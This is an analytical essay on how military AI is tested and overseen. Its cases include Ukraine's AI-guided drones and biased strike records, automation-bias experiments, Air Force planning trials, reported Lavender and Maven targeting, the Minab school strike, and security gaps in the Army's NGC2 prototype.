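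None of the documents required for codification is specifically about AI. If a manufacturer declares that its software recognizes vehicles from a kilometer away, it has to support the claim with results. If it declares only range, speed and payload, its file can be complete without any evidence of what the software locks on to, or what happens when two vehicles cross. Codification therefore covers the airframe better than the AI. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the ministry has also begun to codify AI modules as separate components. This at least makes it possible to see which module a drone carries. The ministry's guidance requires new tests when a change improves a product's performance or alters its operating conditions. Retraining a model ought to count as such a change, but the guidance doesn't mention it.

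Units had long been using AI guidance in combat before its first large test under a single scenario, in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometers, acquire a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the ministry reports that six of the seven companies passed and that it recommended their products for purchase.

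Three attempts reveal little about a single drone. If its true chance of a hit is p, its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time fails about one test in five. The results are more informative about the group. If all seven products hit only half the time, six or more would pass in only about 6% of such tests, so most of them are probably better than that in these conditions. But the test can't show which of the six is best. The published scenario also includes no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. Brave1 has flown other drones under several kinds of jamming in range trials with eight manufacturers. Prus reported in *Ukraine tests new long-range FPV drones as Brave1 accelerates battlefield deployment* that some completed the full set of tests.

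### What the AI does

Many of Ukraine's small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. A jammer can cut the radio link, and so can hills or houses as the drone descends. AI terminal guidance takes over for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks the target's image and steers toward the target even if the link fails. One such module, the TFL-1, covers the final 400–500 meters, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*.

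The ministry stresses that a human still decides on each strike. CSIS adds that operators can override the automatic functions, but only with a working link. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call off the attack when someone walks up to the vehicle in the few seconds between the decision and the hit. That delay could matter a great deal in a village, though it usually matters little in an empty field.

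Automatic target recognition does more by finding and labeling vehicles in the video. CSIS reports that its range has grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and to two kilometers in the best conditions. Developers train small models on small sets of images so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. But these sets cover fewer seasons and disguises, so engineers must constantly retrain the models as the enemy changes its camouflage.

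Delta is Ukraine's shared map of the battlefield. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* traces it to Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that started it in 2016. Kreps, however, described it as a top-down program with NATO sponsorship. NATO was interested in Delta, which won one of its hackathons in 2017, but the volunteers had already started it. The ministry took Delta over in 2023. Officers told CSIS that Delta had made its official rival, Dzvin, irrelevant.

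Developers have added AI to the Delta battlefield map while troops were using it. Combat results are even harder to interpret for a map than for a drone, which either hits or misses. A wrong label on a map may contribute to a bad decision hours later, and people may never trace the decision back to the label.

AI is spreading quickly in Ukraine's drones. In 2024 the military began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year. By September 2026 the military was using more than 70 types of AI system to strike targets, and the Brave1 Market listed 46 AI products, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026).

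### The reported hit rates

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The manufacturers want to sell guidance modules, and the officers may remember the successes best. CSIS also summarizes the gain as "three to four times", a phrase that Breaking Defense repeated in March 2025. However, the reported percentages imply a success rate 3.5 to 8 times as high, so "three to four times" matches only the low end of that range.

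CSIS also reports that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the hit rates, since a crew needs an average of about eight drones per hit at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. But the match is weak confirmation if the same people supplied both sets of numbers.

The hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit and what counts as an attempt. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect such a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point on the target. If crews launch 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on to a target and 45 of those hit, the guidance has succeeded in 75% of its attempts, but the crews have hit with 45% of their drones. Engineers can use the first figure to compare modules, and commanders can use the second to decide how many drones to bring.

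Pilots confirm that the modules help. One with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometers away and said, "Without additional guidance we wouldn’t have reached it", according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relayed a Reuters report. He can judge well whether he could have flown the last stretch by hand, but the hit doesn't prove what the target was.

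The ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Because this is a count rather than a success rate, it would rise tenfold if crews flew ten times as many AI-guided sorties, even if the guidance had not improved.

AI guidance very likely improves a drone's chance of hitting its target, because jamming and terrain cut the link between pilot and drone, and a drone without guidance then usually misses. The size of the advantage is uncertain and will depend on the amount of jamming. AI guidance may add little when the link holds and the pilot is good.

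### What combat shows that a range does not

Combat tests equipment against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. At Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine, many Ukrainian jammers worked mainly around 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz, the frequencies of Russia's commercial Mavic drones. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubikon, switched to around 3 gigahertz, which made most available jammers useless. A Ukrainian drone operator told Columbia SIPA, "we took a lot of casualties". His unit asked for help through Brave1 and received jammers with a wider range within a month.

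The old jammers would presumably have passed a range test against the drones their makers designed them to stop. But the makers had tested against the enemy's earlier drones, and the enemy had since changed them. This is a harsh form of distribution shift because an opponent causes it on purpose.

Estimates of how fast Russia adapts vary. A Brave1 manager told Forces News that it takes around three months to counter the latest technology. Executives told CSIS that Russian forces once needed a month or more but now might need as little as two or three days. Both can be true because a crew can change a frequency overnight, while an army takes months to receive new equipment. Russia also copies what works. In May 2025, it began serial production of a drone that homes in on a chosen target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

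A brigade under attack also can't wait for a clear day, as a manufacturer can for its trial. CSIS lists sensors that malfunction in harsh conditions among the problems that have slowed the wider use of AI, along with trouble tracking fast or camouflaged targets.

Combat also involves tired and inexperienced pilots, so a range test can underrate AI. A rested expert on a range may hit almost as often by hand as with the module, but a pilot at the front who has barely slept may not. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so much of the benefit may go to crews who would otherwise rarely hit their targets.

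Engineers also hear about faults quickly. A soldier who buys equipment for his unit told Forces News that he can phone a manufacturer late at night, and some companies keep engineers in workshops near the front. If a crew calls to complain that a module keeps locking on to bushes, the developer learns of a fault that a count of successful strikes would not reveal.

### What the strike records leave out

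A unit earns ePoints for a successful strike and nothing for a miss, so crews have little reason to upload video of their misses. Uploading takes time, and a miss may make the crew look bad in a system that ranks units. Some misses also leave no useful video. If jamming cuts the video along with the controls, the pilot's recording stops before the end of the flight, and only a second drone overhead can show what happened. Jamming can hide hits in the same way, and jammed flights are the ones for which crews most need AI guidance.

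Crews also differ widely. About 400 units take part in the points scheme, and the top 50 account for around 70% of recorded strikes. These top units earn more points, so they can buy more of the equipment they want. A drone that good crews prefer will have good results even if it is no better than the others.

Suppose that experienced crews hit with 60% of their sorties and new crews with 20%, whichever of two drones they fly. Experienced crews fly 80 of drone A's 100 sorties but only 20 of drone B's 100. Drone A then hits 52 times and drone B 28 times, so drone A seems almost twice as good, although the two are identical. Commanders could also give AI-guided drones to new crews because the drones are easier to fly, which would make them look worse than they are. Comparing the drones within each crew would remove most of the bias, as long as the crew doesn't save one of them for the easy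 targets.

Changes in point values also make the results harder to interpret. When tanks earn more points, crews go looking for tanks, which are more difficult to destroy than parked trucks. A drone's results may then get worse because units have started using it against tougher targets.

The most serious omission is strikes on the wrong target. A crew that hits a civilian car or its own side's vehicle earns nothing by sending in the video and may be punished if it does, so the strike records will contain hardly any such cases, however many there are. If one strike hit the wrong target for every thousand confirmed successes, there would have been about 820 such strikes in 2025. A database of confirmed successes can't show whether the real number is higher or lower.

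All this matters more now that spending depends on the records. In March 2026 the ministry began to generate its drone requests from battlefield data instead of compiling them by hand. In *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement following NAPC recommendations*, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency welcomed the allocation of most of the money to drones with demonstrated effectiveness. It has good reason to, because a large collection of strike videos makes it harder for an official to favor a friend's drone company. But if the records are biased, the ministry can still buy the wrong drones without any corruption.

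Combat results also go out of date. If Russia needs three months to adapt, an average over the past year mostly reflects drones and jammers that have since changed. Counting only the last month's flights avoids this problem but gives a smaller sample.

### Working back to the true hit rate

Missing videos inflate the recorded hit rate when crews upload hits more often than misses. If crews fly 200 sorties with a drone and hit 80 times, the true hit rate is 40%. If they upload videos of 90% of the hits (72) and 40% of the misses (48), the records show 72 hits in 120 flights, or 60%.

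In general, if h is the true hit rate, u the share of hits that crews upload and m the share of misses, then:

recorded hit rate = hu / (hu + (1 − h)m)

The recorded rate is right only when u and m are equal. If crews upload no misses, every drone that hits anything has a recorded rate of 100%.

Worse, crews who report conscientiously make their drone look bad. A second drone might hit 100 times in 200 sorties, with crews who upload 90% of their hits and 90% of their misses. Its recorded hit rate is 90 out of 180, or 50%. It is the better drone, but a buyer who compares that rate with the first drone's 60% will choose the first.

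The simplest correction is to count launches. FPV attack drones rarely come back, so a unit can estimate its launches from the number of drones its storeroom has issued. If it issued 200 of the first drone and the database has 120 videos, 80 flights are missing. The 60% hit rate in the videos amounts to 72 hits, so the rate across all 200 flights is between 36%, if all 80 missed, and 76%, if all 80 hit. That range is too wide for choosing a drone, but it shows how unreliable the 60% figure was.

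Checking how a small random sample of the missing flights ended narrows the range a lot. In this example, eight of the 80 missing flights were hits, so a random sample of 20 should include about two. Applying that 10% rate to all 80 adds eight hits to the 72, which gives an estimated overall hit rate of 40%. With only 20 flights in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate still runs from about 37% to 49%, but all of it is well below 60%.

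Logging every flight from the start would be better. At takeoff, before anyone knows how the flight will end, the pilot's control station could open a record with the drone's serial number, the crew and the version of the guidance software. Afterward the crew would add the intended target, the weather and jamming, whether the pilot switched on the guidance, and the result. "Unknown" has to be one of the permitted results, or crews will guess. In addition to the points it awards for destruction, Brave1 could award a few for a complete record, whatever the result.

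Offering points won't get a crew to report that it has killed a civilian. To find such deaths, someone outside the unit needs to review a random sample of the raw video, including flights for which nobody claimed a success. Local people's reports of harm would also help, because they don't depend on what the crew chose to upload.

### The Ukrainian case, and a country at peace

Ukrainian officials know they have given up checks, and they have a strong argument for doing so, which is speed. Before the full-scale invasion, Ukraine took about 11 years on average to acquire a new capability. It has cut that to 18 months, and to as little as six months for small expendable systems, according to CSIS. The deputy defence minister, Mstyslav Banik, said in InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026) that the classic supply system is too slow for modern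 war. The ministry called an earlier process of paperwork and tests "unreasonably long", according to Ukrinform's *Gov't endorses motion to speed up delivery of drones, e-warfare capabilities*.

A brigade under attack usually has no tested drone to choose instead, so its alternatives are to fly an older drone that hits 10–20% of the time or to send soldiers. Even if the interviews behind CSIS's figures greatly exaggerate the benefit, and guidance raises the hit rate only from 15% to 40%, a crew would need an average of 2.5 drones per hit instead of almost seven. A six-month trial would give a more precise hit rate, but the enemy would have changed its jammers twice by then. If a drone proves useless, the unit can order a different one and have it in about a week.

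This argument is persuasive about whether a drone hits what the pilot chose, but much weaker about what else it hits, because there is hardly any feedback on wrong targets like the feedback that corrects a poor hit rate. Even during an invasion, a ministry could review a sample of videos without delaying any deliveries.

A country at peace does not get hundreds of thousands of combat results a year, so if it drops the tests before purchase, it has no combat record to replace them. The US Army opened its own drone marketplace in March 2026, with ratings of one to five stars, but soldiers in training can rate only how a drone performs in training. Delaying a purchase by a month for testing also does much less harm in peacetime, because nobody is dying for lack of the drone.

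Ukraine's own results are an imperfect substitute. Foreign companies can try out their products at the front through a Brave1 program called Test in Ukraine. A drone that fails there deserves suspicion anywhere, but one that succeeds is only known to have worked with Ukrainian crews against the jammers Russia was using that month. CSIS wants the United States to copy much of the Ukrainian system but agrees that it is "not a one-to-one template". Columbia SIPA points out that Ukrainian soldiers order equipment and send feedback on their personal phones, which American classification practices don't allow.

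An army that isn't fighting can run better experiments. It can assign drones to crews at random, fly each one 100 times instead of three, and put tractors and delivery vans among the targets. It can also adopt the parts of the Ukrainian system that don't depend on a war, such as unit budgets and direct contact with engineers, while avoiding the gaps in Ukraine's evidence.

Ukraine itself doesn't rely only on battlefield results and units' preferences. In October the ministry was moving purchases to tenders decided mainly by lowest price, according to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026). This makes the minimum standard for a bid more important. Although Ukraine had more combat data than any other country could show, in September it had seven companies fly the same course at the same kind of target before it decided which guidance modules to recommend.

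## Testing the operator and the tool together

In the September trial of Ukrainian guidance modules, pilots had to take their hands off the controls, so the trial tested the modules alone. With most decision-support systems, a person is supposed to check the output before anyone acts on it, so the number of wrong outputs that get through depends on that person as well as on the software. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) point out in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on how well the equipment performs rather than on how it fits in with its operators.

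### From the tool's error rate to the team's

Suppose that 10% of a tool's outputs are wrong. If a reviewer checks every output and catches 90% of the errors, 1% of the outputs are still wrong when they leave the reviewer's desk. If the reviewer is busy and checks only a fifth of the outputs, picked at random, 8.2% are still wrong. In general, if e is the tool's error rate, c the share of outputs the reviewer checks and d the share of errors they catch when they check, then:

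team error rate = e(1 − cd)

Suppose a tool gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and reviewers correct 90% of the errors in the outputs they check. A team that checks every output leaves 1% of them wrong. A team using the same software that checks a random fifth leaves 8.2% wrong, about eight times as many. A reviewer who knows the tool's weak spots can do better with the same effort. If the fifth they choose to check contains 60% of the errors, 4.6% of the outputs are left wrong.

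A more accurate tool can even make a team less accurate. Suppose an update halves the tool's error rate to 5%, and the reviewer, who has come to trust it, goes from checking everything to checking a fifth. The team's error rate then rises from 1% to 4.1%. Some evidence suggests that people do relax this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

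The formula leaves out the opposite mistake, in which people disregard a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. According to Kreps, investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. On either account, testing Aegis without its crew would not have revealed the problem.

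Two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 were closer to automation bias. Faults in the missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to the accidents, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that Patriot units had defaulted to the automated settings as standard practice.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten more aircraft, each with some features partly or wholly hidden, and had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers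 described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right. After receiving the advice, participants could change their answer.

In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

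The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer is not always a mistake, since much of the advice was correct. Participants had also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively. So the experiment is better evidence about who defers to AI than about who defers too much.

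Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

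The 8% understates how often the cadets were wrong when the AI was wrong, because it leaves out cases where they had already given the wrong answer before they saw the advice. In practice rounds the cadets were wrong 23% of the time. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as good, they ended up wrong in roughly 31% of the trials with bad advice (23% + 8%) and caught about 69% of the AI's errors, well short of the 90% in the example above. The true figure may be lower, because they were also working against the clock. By the same calculation, the public caught only about a third.

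The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% of trials. This figure seems misleading as evidence that distrust of AI is a far bigger problem than excessive trust. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so 44% of all trials is nearly nine-tenths of those with correct advice, and the cadets can't have started with a wrong answer in that many. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

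More important for testers, cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, but after only 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues consider this good judgment, and in real life it would be if the label were accurate. But in the experiment, the "tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. Soldiers who hear that a tool has been tested will probably question it less, even if the test covered an older version or a different task.

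The experiment took a median of 12 minutes and the cadets earned only a tiny amount of course credit, so it can't show what a tired targeting officer does in the tenth hour of a shift. It also left out errors of omission, in which the tool fails to flag something important and the operator doesn't look for it. And because the AI was wrong about half the time, participants had no chance to get used to a tool that is nearly always right.

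### The Air Force's planning trials

In a series of Air Force trials in Las Vegas in 2025, serving officers planned attacks with the help of software. In the second trial, teams with AI tools competed against teams without them at matching weapons to targets. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the teams without AI took about 16 minutes to produce three. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the trials, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One kind of mistake was choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud.

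The U.S. Air Force said the software was as accurate as humans, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person checking 6,000 solutions in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. A commander needs only a few good options per problem, so the software has to rank its solutions, and the commander will see only the top ones.

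AI did much better in the third trial. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable, compared with 97% of the best tool's. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the 97% is for the best of several tools, and that Air Force training doesn't usually cover the kind of scenario the organizers chose. The simulation also lacked weather, which had caused trouble in the second trial, so the organizers added its effects by hand.

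Still, a human success rate of 48% is a strong argument for giving planners some help. It also raises doubts about the usual safeguard of human review. If officers produce a bad plan about half the time, it isn't obvious that they can recognize one from a machine. Judging a plan may be easier than making one, but the Air Force would have to test that. Officers said their trust in the tools grew during the trial, which is good only if they still catch the remaining errors. The published results don't include how many of the AI's bad plans they accepted.

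### Lavender and the sample check

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case in which testing the tool alone reportedly led people to check its output less. For *‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, 2024), Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found 90% correct, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

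The Israeli military denied this. It said it didn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the military's records.

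If the sample check took place as the officers described, it gave a fairly precise estimate of Lavender's error rate but didn't test whether officers would catch the errors. With 270 of 300 selections correct, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 86% to 93%. But an error rate of 10% among 37,000 people means 3,700 people wrongly marked, and a 20-second check of someone's sex would catch few of them. The estimate would also apply only to the confidence threshold in use at the time. If commanders later accepted less certain matches to get more targets, the error rate would have been higher. And the checkers could only compare Lavender's selections with the army's other intelligence, which could itself be wrong.

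### A thousand targets a day in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. The Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds. In the exercise, a cell of 20 people matched a staff of 2,000. If 20 reviewers had split these targets equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

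Neither the 86 seconds that critics tend to quote nor the 29 minutes that a defender could quote shows whether the review was adequate. The military hasn't published how many people reviewed targets that day. Analysts may also have prepared many of the targets months or years earlier, when they had plenty of time, in which case the first day's pace reflects how fast officers could assign weapons to an existing list. Many targets may have been buildings on the same base, which a reviewer can check together. Review time also depends on the target, ranging from perhaps a few minutes for a radar on a bare hilltop to perhaps a day for an office block in a town.

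More time doesn't help a reviewer who can see only an old satellite image or an outdated database entry. To judge the review, an assessor would need to know what information the reviewers looked at, how old that information was and how many targets they rejected.

It isn't clear what the figure counts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the software, which had Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, "suggested" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If people checked the suggestions and struck only some of them, that would be evidence of a working review, but striking every one would be a reason to ask more questions.

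The Pentagon emphasizes speed in its own account. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he wrote that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours, so the "seconds" presumably refer to a single step. He didn't say in the statement how often reviewers turned down a target. With 13,000 targets to check, one of the two reviewers in the example at the start of this section would let through about 130 errors and the other about 1,070. The real number is unknown, but at this scale the quality of checking could change it by hundreds.

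### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southeastern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The Decoder, relying on a Los Angeles Times report, estimates that 120 children were killed.

The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. American forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. Officers at US Central Command had worked out the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources who spoke to The Washington Post (2026) also thought an intelligence error in the target list was probably the cause.

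Accounts differ on why nobody corrected the error. According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people preparing the strike missed the analyst's note because the systems weren't connected. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources, who said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform had built-in alerts for this. Both accounts could be true, since an alert that a record is old is different from a note that a building has become a school, but they call for different remedies. Connecting the systems would fix the first problem, but officials who skip alerts to save time would probably skip a better-informed alert too.

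Newsweek's article lists over-reliance on AI as a third cause, citing press reports based on accounts from American officials. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

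No public evidence shows that an AI model selected the school or ranked it as a target. In wars without any AI, officers have also attacked the wrong building because of old records. Even without a software fault, the system as a whole could still be at fault. If the software let officers process targets so fast that re-verifying them became the slowest step, they would have been more tempted to skip it. AI might also have prevented the strike, because software that searched every database could have found the analyst's note. To judge these possibilities, investigators would need the logs of what the officers saw and which alerts they dismissed.

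The legal criticism doesn't depend on AI's role. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence violated the law-of-war duty to take all feasible precautions. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the Iranian navy buildings on the same block were lawful targets, so the dispute is mainly about the school building.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its findings. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official said the delay after that was due to failures that went back years and needed more examination. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, as of early July, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although an official told the agency that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.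 Members of Congress demanded the report that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

The accounts since then are second-hand. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) comes from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, though it attributes its account to officials involved in the investigation. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after November 3 at the earliest. According to Newsweek, the findings were still unreleased on November 26.

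### How to test a team

None of these accounts attributes the problem at Minab to software mistaking one kind of object for another, so a more accurate image-recognition model would not have helped. Testing the officers and the software together might have revealed the weakness, if the testers had included some outdated records. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls it critical to test "calibrated trust" and human-machine teaming. A unit can run a basic version of this test itself, using a training copy of the software that is not connected to weapons.

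Testers first need a set of cases with known answers, including some in which the tool's output is wrong. They then randomly assign people to work through the cases with or without the tool. Suppose the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. People without it get 80% right, both in those 100 cases and in the other 900. People with it get 95% of the 900 right, but only 60 of the 100. The tool raises the total from 800 correct answers to 915, but it also leads to 20 more mistakes in the cases where it is wrong. Whether it is worth using depends on what those 20 mistakes are. If they are civilian buildings marked as barracks, the unit may be better off without the tool for that task, despite the higher total.

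Testers who plant errors should keep them rare, because people who expect errors look harder. If the real tool is wrong 2% of the time, about one case in 50 should contain an error. At that rate, however, a test with 60 planted errors needs 3,000 cases. At two minutes each, those cases take 100 hours of work, which a cell of 20 people could do in five hours. If they catch 48 of the 60 errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 88%.

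Some seeded errors should be omissions, such as a launcher that is visible in the image but has no label. Testers should also include correct outputs that look odd and count how many the team rejects. Otherwise the team can get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and a crew trained that way might repeat the mistake made by the crew of the Vincennes.

To simulate degraded data, testers can blur images, cut off a sensor feed or leave out weather information. They should also plant records that were once correct but are now outdated. For example, a record might describe a building as part of a base, while a newer image in another database shows a playground. The testers can then see whether anyone looks for the newer image, and whether people dismiss the software's warning that the record is old. If the newer image is in a system that the team can't open, the testers have found a fault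 that operators can't fix by being more careful.

Testers can easily vary the time pressure by giving the same team similar cases with 30 minutes for each, then five minutes, then 72 seconds. Each person would have 72 seconds per decision if a cell of 20 made the 1,000 decisions an hour the Army hopes for. The catch rate will probably fall at some point, and a commander should know where before setting the pace of an operation. Repeating part of the test at the end of a long shift would show how much further fatigue lowers the catch rate.

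Kreps recommends giving several units the same inputs in an exercise and comparing their responses. She writes that NATO members already apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems, so one team might fire on a recommendation that another holds for human review. The comparison takes little effort because testers can detect an error without knowing the right answer. For example, if two units disagree about whether a truck is military, at least one of them is wrong.

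Two units that give the same answer to identical inputs may both be wrong. Suppose each unit gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 18% of cases and both be wrong in 1%. If they make most of their mistakes by accepting the same wrong output from the same tool, they might disagree in only 2% of cases and both be wrong in 9%. The second pair would look far more consistent in an exercise, so testers should plant known errors in at least some of the identical inputs.

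## Checking access, logs and exposed data

Few of the tools that troops adopt go through a test like that. For many, the only check before use is the authorization to operate, whose purpose United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) describes as "fundamentally security-driven". The authorization determines where the software may run but doesn't establish whether its answers are right.

One approval can also cover many sites. In February 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency extended its authorization of Palantir's cloud service to front-line sites, on any hardware the customer chooses, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward*. That helps a division that wants to move its servers onto a truck. But the approval would be the same whether a targeting model missed 10% of vehicles or 70%.

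Approvals may soon come faster. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the process can take two years, and his department is trying out AI agents for some of the paperwork, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. If the agents work, approving a tool could take less time than testing its answers, and units will be more tempted to treat approval as enough.

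### A prototype in eight weeks, and a memo

In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, a $100 million contract to prototype Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system of tablets, radios, servers and applications, some of which use AI. NGC2 gives soldiers and commanders a shared view of the battlefield. Anduril's partners include Palantir and Microsoft. Army leaders started the program, but the 4th Infantry Division has shaped it through a series of exercises, much as the 18th Airborne Corps shaped Maven.

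Anduril said it had a working version in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract. It had a head start because its networking software had been part of an Army experiment earlier that year, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). The field test was apparently the exercise that began on September 15, the division's first with the prototype. Anduril said howitzer crews using the new system fired in seconds, while crews using the old one were delayed.

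Ten days before that exercise, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report, gives the reasons. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One of these had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

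Open access and missing logs are much worse together than either is alone. Suppose an enemy steals the log-ins of 10 soldiers in a division of 10,000. If each account can open only what its owner needs, the enemy sees the data those 10 soldiers need. Without limits, one stolen log-in gives access to all the data. If there are also no logs, the Army can't find out which files the enemy opened, so it has to assume the enemy read them all.

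The vulnerability counts are harder to interpret because code scanners report many faults that an attacker could never reach. The memo listed the 200-odd faults in each of three applications as awaiting assessment, so the counts don't show how many of them an attacker could have used.

### Did the check fail or work?

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had simply turned on existing software features that the first prototype lacked. He also accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That may well be true, but it answers little of the memo, which reported the code faults in other companies' applications and the access problem in the system as a whole.

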